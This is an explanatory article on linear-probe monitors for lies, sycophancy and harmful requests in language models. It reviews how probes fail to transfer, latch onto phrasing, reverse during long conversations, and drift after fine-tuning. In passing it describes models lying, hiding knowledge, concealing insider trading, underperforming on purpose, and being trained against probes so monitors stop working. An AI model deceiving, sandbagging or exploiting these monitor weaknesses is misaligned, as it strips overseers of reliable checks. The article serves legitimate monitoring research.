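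For a two-dimensional example, suppose the test data contain equal numbers of lies at (10, z) and honest answers at (−10, z), where z is noise with a variance of 1. A probe from other data has weights (1, 3), and a probe trained on data like these has weights (1, −3). Both separate the lies well, because the second coordinate varies too little to matter, and its weights could easily be accidents of training. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite probes. The first coordinate has a variance of 100, so the Mahalanobis cosine is

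(100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83.

The probe trained on other data scores lies at 10 + 3z and honest answers at −10 + 3z, so it ranks almost every pair correctly, as the second figure suggests.

The ordinary cosine can also overstate how well a probe will work. Suppose the lies are at (1, z) and the honest answers are at (−1, z), where z has a variance of 100. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. A probe with weights (5, 1) has an ordinary cosine of 0.98 with the perfect probe, but most of the variation in its scores comes from z. Its Mahalanobis cosine with the perfect probe is 0.45, and if z follows a bell curve, its AUROC is only 0.76.

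In Llama-3.3-70B, the truth data vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights in the remaining directions hardly affect its scores, but they do affect the ordinary cosine. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. On five types of artificial data, the Mahalanobis cosine's R² was always above 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's ranged from 0.01 to 0.55.

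The link to correlation also makes the near-perfect prediction less surprising. If the probe trained on the target data is almost perfect, its scores nearly match the labels, so a probe that correlates with it must also do well. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with different lie datasets. The Mahalanobis cosine again predicted transfer better than the ordinary cosine (an R² of 0.82 against 0.19), but the correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels predicted it better still (0.93).

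The measure is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because training the second probe requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie. A researcher who has those examples can test the first probe on them directly.

### Chat models and their base versions

Sycophantic lies were closer to other falsehoods before developers turned the models into assistants. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which have learned only to predict text. In the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. (The 70B figure is higher than the earlier 0.55, probably because these probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.) The probes' directions were also more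 similar to one another in the base models.

The researchers suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But the comparison does not show that the change in geometry causes the sycophancy, and in the Qwen models the gap appeared only with the stronger penalty. Even 0.74 is too low for a useful monitor, so a developer would need to train the probe on examples of sycophancy in either case.

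Some probes still work after the model they were trained on is post-trained. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to eight models built from them, four of them chat models and four trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the main test changed by no more than 0.03. This is probably partly because a probe's output doesn't change when activations move at right angles to its weights. The new models received the same kind of prompt as the old ones in this test, and a new kind of prompt was harder for the probes.

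### Learning the phrasing instead of the harm

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but is not the concept itself. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found an example in probes for malicious requests. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions, then tested it on other datasets. The table shows the percentage of requests that probes for Llama-3.1-70B classified correctly.

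| Test data | Trained on BeaverTails questions | Trained on Forbidden Questions |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training collections | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 85.6% | 94.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 16.7% | 0.4% |

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first built a simple text classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It correctly classified 84 to 100% of new examples from the training collections, usually more than 95%, so the probes' near-perfect results there did not require any understanding of harm.

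They then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8 to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded them, the figure rose to between 83 and 100%. The content was harmless in both versions, so the probes must have been reacting to the phrasing. The probes also responded to alarming words, flagging 40 to 80% of harmless requests such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program).

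When the researchers asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on each of four collections. Probes on earlier layers and a small neural network used as a probe had much the same weakness as the main probes.

The drop from 99.4% to 0.5% may exaggerate the damage, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. A probe can rank the cases well and still detect no lies if its threshold is wrong. Al Zami and colleagues found an example in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open-weight models. In one part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on these denials but detected none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. A developer could fix this by setting a new threshold on a few labelled examples, though that would not help a probe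 that ranks the cases badly.

### The baseline every probe should beat

A probe is worth having only if it outperforms a classifier that uses just the text. Both should be trained on the same examples, and the comparison should include new data in which the wording does not reveal the correct label.

Tsatsos's probes passed this test on one dataset and nearly failed it on another. The first dataset, XSTest, deliberately uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts. The best text classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, had an AUROC of 0.728, while the four probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. Each test used prompt types missing from the training data.

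The second dataset, OR-Bench, contains toxic prompts and prompts that only sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.640 on it and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, so the weakest probe beat the classifier by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the prompts that only sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. At a threshold where they caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, they caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes had evidently learned more than individual words, but part of what they learned was how dangerous requests sound.

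For lies, a text baseline can be as simple as checking whether the model denies knowing something. In the Liars' Bench data on hazardous knowledge, the model denies knowing in nearly all the lies and admits to knowing in most of the honest answers. This check gives an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B without reading any activations. A probe that scores 0.91 on these data may therefore have learned to detect denials rather than lies.

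### How well do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to train on more kinds of data. Ying and colleagues tested their combined probe only on kinds of lies it had seen in training, so its success does not show that it would catch a new kind. Al Zami and colleagues ran a stricter test in Llama-3.3-70B. They left out one of six datasets at a time and trained probes on the other five. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.850 on the missing dataset, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset, so variety helped a good deal even with a kind of lie that was absent from the training data.

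Another approach is to restrict which directions a probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive role-play. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then described the role-play activations by their 100 strongest principal components and looked for a subset that would transfer. The scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832 when they used labelled test examples to choose about 15 components but still fitted the weights on role-play alone. The role-play data could therefore have produced a much better probe than ordinary training did.

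That selection unfairly uses the test labels, so a second version chose components without them. A language model compared the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated how well it might carry over to other situations. The 19 components with the best ratings gave 0.881 on insider trading, recovering 78% of the possible gain, but only 0.662 on underperformance, recovering 25%. Both results come from a single model and a single training set.

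Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used role-play to choose the directions a probe can use. They had a model answer the same questions in eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each role into one vector and found the three main directions in which these vectors differ. The probe receives only an activation's components along those three directions. In two small Llama models, most probes transferred better with this method, especially where ordinary probes had transferred badly, but some did worse on data similar to their training data.

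The original method did not carry over to Llama-3.3-70B, where Al Zami and colleagues measured an average transfer AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. A simpler version did better. They added ten roles about having or lacking knowledge, then subtracted the average honest role from the average deceptive one to get a single direction without any labelled lies. The last column shows the share of lies this version caught with a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers.

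| Model | Transfer AUROC, ordinary probes | Transfer AUROC, persona direction | Lies caught by persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.732 | 0.916 | 47% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.746 | 0.921 | 43% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.716 | 0.810 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.559 | 0.453 | 2% |

The failure on Qwen remains unexplained. Qwen often didn't stay in its roles, but new prompts that largely fixed this barely improved the direction. The success on Llama looks smaller without the data on hazardous knowledge, because the persona direction then scored about the same (0.917) as a probe trained on all the other datasets together (0.915).

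On the hazardous-knowledge data, the persona direction mostly tracked the wording of the replies. When the researchers kept only lies and honest denials that read exactly "I do not know the answer", the persona direction scored 0.721, while the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored at least 0.733. In an outside competition with other kinds of lies, it averaged 0.705, compared with 0.784 for an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions.

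A direction built to capture what the model knows did better on the identical replies. To build it, Al Zami and colleagues compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the range for random directions. It barely exceeded that range in Qwen and did not exceed it in Gemma. Because the lies and the honest denials still respond to different questions, the direction may reflect something about the questions instead of what the model knows.

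More complex probes have been less successful. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several designs on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using four Liars' Bench datasets. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.47. A probe that also uses products of pairs of activation entries averaged 0.42, and one designed to separate truth from negation averaged 0.48. Probes trained on part of each test dataset averaged 0.93, so the model's activations did contain the information. On denials of hazardous knowledge, nearly every probe trained on other data scored below 0.2. In a separate test on Gemma-2-27B, probes using sparse-autoencoder features did no better than probes using the original activations.

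Moustafa and colleagues also varied the kinds of lie in the training data, using fabrication, omission and exaggeration. Training on all three was never the best choice, which seems to conflict with the benefit of variety in Llama. However, all three kinds came from one collection of conversations, and none resembled a model denying hazardous knowledge under pressure. More kinds of lie may help only if they also vary the circumstances that a probe could mistake for lying. The richer probe designs did help on some models when researchers trained them on the much broader FIBS data.

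Ying and colleagues recommend training probes on the most varied data possible, but they warn that a new kind of deception may still escape detection. Inputs or training that work against a probe can also defeat it.

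## Can a direction change its meaning after a probe is trained?

A probe's weights stay fixed after training, but the activations it reads change as the conversation continues and as developers update the model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) that a truth probe can start to score false answers above true ones within a single conversation. Other studies have tested what happens to a probe when the model is trained further.

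### A truth probe on opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They assembled general yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The correct answer was "yes" for half of them. They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation vector at the answer. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represents even answers it would not give itself. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate right answers from wrong ones and tested it on held-out questions.

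They summarise the result as a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the right answer and a⁻ the wrong one, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where the sum runs over all the questions. A positive margin means that right answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that wrong answers do. Here are invented scores for two questions, before and after a conversation about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions:

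| Question | Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | No (right) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Yes (wrong) | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Can chakras cure infections? | No (right) | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Can chakras cure infections? | Yes (wrong) | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The margin is 4.0 + 2.5 = 6.5 before the conversation and 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 after it. The total doesn't show that the probe still ranks the answers about sound correctly, so Lampinen and colleagues calculate separate margins for general questions and for questions on the conversation's topic.

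The margin also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. If the conversation had lowered all four scores by a further 2, the margin would still be −0.5, but a monitor that flags every score below zero would also flag the true answer about sound.

In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers. The model gave two, one of them that all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. After the announcement, the probe separated right from wrong answers to new questions much less well, and over the next two exchanges the margin between them became negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

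The model did as the user asked, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe may therefore have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is the true one unless the user asks otherwise. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data. The new probe needed a direction that identified the true answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

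### Conversations that reverse the scores

This more robust probe still failed in two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a role-play, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both texts as though Gemma had written the chatbot's side, which it had not. By the end of each, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic was negative, while the margin for general questions had changed little.

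The model's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

People disagree about whether a language model could be conscious, so some of the "correct" answers in the third row are debatable. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the probe reversed on them too.

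The result was similar when the researchers repeated only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal did not depend on replaying replies written by someone else. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was taking.

Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after the model supplied a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. Reading or writing false claims is therefore not enough to reverse the scores. It seems to matter whether the model presents the claims as its own, but the number of turns may matter too, because each story took up only one exchange.

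One more exchange could undo part of the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model it was being evaluated and asking it to review its replies, then a reply in which the model criticised its earlier ones. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but stayed below zero. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

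The reversals appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which may follow long conversations less well. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B also showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly (52.2%) for the researchers to test it on the longer conversations.

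The effect of steering could also reverse. At the token before the answer, the researchers found a direction that predicts whether the right answer is "yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" with no earlier conversation or after the consciousness conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. Because the direction comes from a different token, this experiment does not show whether Gemma uses the direction that the factuality probe reads.

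Lampinen and colleagues tested only a handful of conversations, so it is unclear how often scores reverse in ordinary use. Smaller effects of context were already known. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even context irrelevant to whether a sentence is true had a sizeable effect on the sentence's position along truth directions. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), the direction for agreement changed gradually from turn to turn, so the researchers fitted one probe to all turns together.

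Some probes are more stable. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, instructing each model to take on a high or low level of the state. Between turns 2 and 10, the probes still clearly separated the two levels in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and state.

### Beliefs, roles or a faulty probe?

Lampinen and colleagues think the scores reverse because the model represents as true whatever fits the role it is playing. They consider this more likely than the conversation changing what the model believes. A change in belief could explain why the model's answers changed along with the probe's scores. But in the scripted argument the scores changed with every switch of sides, and something that reverses with each message can hardly be called a belief. Role-playing would also explain why stories had little effect, since telling a story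 doesn't involve claiming that it is true.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to distinguish role-playing from belief. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and used a probe to score false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They also wrote such claims into the conversation as the model's own answers, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded how often the model stuck to the claim. The probe scores below are scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

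| Training | Rise in probe score | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful data that makes the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

The misaligned model's rise in the last row is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Assigning the role through a prompt alone also changed the scores only slightly, although the model played the part convincingly. A model can therefore play a role without representing the role's false claims as true, but some kinds of training make it represent them as closer to true.

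These small changes contrast with the reversals in Gemma. The studies used different models and probes. A prompt that assigns a role may also have less effect than several turns in which the model has already committed to a claim, but neither study tested this explanation.

It is also possible that the probe never measured truth. Training on opposite-day examples rules out only one other thing it might have measured. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for others by testing eight earlier probes on three models, including Gemma 3 27B. The models answered questions both as a normal assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted false answers given in a role as lies because they contradict the model's default answers.

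In the first version, each answer came after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the role prompt. In a harder version, the true and false answers both came after the role prompt. In another test, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but only the false answer used them, so the true answer disobeyed the prompt. The table shows AUROCs for five probes in Llama 3.3 70B, by training data.

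| Training data | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
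| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 in the last column, and the exception had its scores reversed in two of the study's four other tests. The earlier probes had apparently learned to detect obedience along with truth. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. As expected, it scored perfectly in the last column, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. It also did best in the role-play tests, for which they had not trained it, scoring at least 0.900 in every one across all three models.

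A direction can therefore keep tracking the default truth during role-play in Gemma 3 27B, the model whose scores reversed in the chakras conversation. This makes a faulty probe a more plausible explanation for the reversal, but doesn't establish it, because von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges. Faulty probing and role-play could also both be involved. If the training data never separate what is true from what the current character would assert, a probe can learn to track either one.

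A monitor gives the wrong answer in either case. Better training data can fix a probe that learned the wrong thing, but it cannot help if the model no longer represents the true answer at that point in the conversation.

### How further training can rotate a direction

Further training changes the model, so even the same text can produce different activations. In an invented example with two coordinates, harmful requests are centred on (1, 0) and harmless ones on (−1, 0), and both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.92.

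Suppose further training rotates the two centres by an angle θ, to (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, −sin θ). They are as far apart as before, so a new probe with weights (cos θ, sin θ) works as well as the old one did before the rotation. The old probe now detects only the part of the distance along its weights, a fraction cos θ of the total.

| Rotation | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|
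| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 120° | 0.24 | 0.92 |

Tsatsos compared this prediction with the performance of probes for harmful requests that he carried over from base models to their successors. In the four models trained on another model's reasoning, the direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, so the old probes should have kept 82 to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. They kept 88 to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that have no weight in the probes. In the chat models, the probes kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others.

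Directions for 38 unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", mostly rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

The old thresholds carried over less well than the rankings. In the models trained on reasoning, the probes flagged 38 to 68% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 29 to 42% in the base models.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger rotation. Nabi compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. In each version, Nabi looked for the direction that separates 200 maths problems from 200 trivia questions, as a stand-in for reasoning versus recall. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 across layers, or an angle of about 63 degrees, yet probes trained on the reinforcement-trained version still had an AUROC of 1.00.

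The information was clearly still there, but Nabi did not run the old probe on the new version, so we don't know whether it would have failed. Even a badly rotated probe can separate two groups that are very far apart. In the invented example, if the centres were 8 standard deviations apart instead of 2, the old probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.995 after a rotation of 63 degrees.

This direction also may not represent reasoning. A classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.991 on the same questions, so the probes may mainly detect mathematical vocabulary. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always rotate directions this much. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that it left the safety direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of at least 0.999. Nabi tested only one trained version, made by someone else, so the large rotation may be specific to that version.

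### Which updates break a probe?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of probes after model updates. Duan trained four kinds of probe on two small chat models, updated the models in up to twelve ways and ran the old probes again, testing 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases and never to below 0.70. LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, lowered it by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and to below 0.70 in about 14%. Applying LoRA to a quantized model lowered it by at least 0.05 in 54% of cases.

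The damage depended heavily on the concept. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar wording. The unsafe-prompt probes used XSTest, the dataset on which Tsatsos's probes continued to work well, so his reassuring result may be partly due to his choice of concept and data. He also chose layers where the probes worked well, while Duan tested the same six layers every time.

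Whether a direction still works for steering after post-training also depends on the concept it represents. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), truth directions from base models still worked as steering vectors in the chat versions, but refusal directions often did not.

In Duan's tests, probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still in the activations. A method that needs no labels also worked. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to A h instead of h. In the two-dimensional example, A would rotate everything back by θ.

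This repaired all 111 damaged cases he tried it on. He counted recovering half the loss as a repair, which is lenient, but the average recovery was nearly complete for personal information and harmfulness. As expected, the repair failed when he fitted A to mismatched pairs of texts.

A probe can also avoid depending on the model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by the angles between its activation vector and those of several hundred fixed reference texts. If an update rotates all the vectors together, these angles stay the same. The method also works between unrelated models, because every model can process the same reference texts.

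On average, probes moved to another model kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, but the results varied by task. Probes that predict the right answer to a multiple-choice question scored 0.962 in their own model and 0.959 in others on the MMLU dataset, but on TruthfulQA their score fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

### When to test a probe again

Duan recommends retesting a probe after any fine-tuning and spot-checking it after quantization. A developer should also retest it when the model stays the same but its use changes, for example when the model gets a new role or starts having much longer conversations.

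The test data should resemble the text the monitor will process. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe trained on three-line versions of conversations did little better than guessing on the full conversations. For a truth probe, Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest inserting questions about the topic under discussion, with known answers, at several points in long conversations. General-knowledge questions alone would have missed the reversals in both of their conversations. Replayed text had much the same effect as live conversation, so developers can run this test on stored transcripts. They should also include cases in which the model is told to answer wrongly, since these exposed faults that ordinary test data did not.

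Checking AUROC alone is not enough. Across all of Duan's updates, the median AUROC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points. The second figure is imprecise because 1% of his harmless test prompts is only one or two prompts.

If the old probe fails, training a new one on the same layer shows whether the information is still there. A new probe can still find it even after developers have trained the model against the old one. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe stopped working, but refitted probes still detected the harmful signal in a rotated direction. If a new probe works, the developer can use it, or map the new model's activations back to the old model's and keep using the old probe. The mapping requires activations from both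 models on the same texts, so developers who want that option have to keep the old model or save its activations before replacing it.
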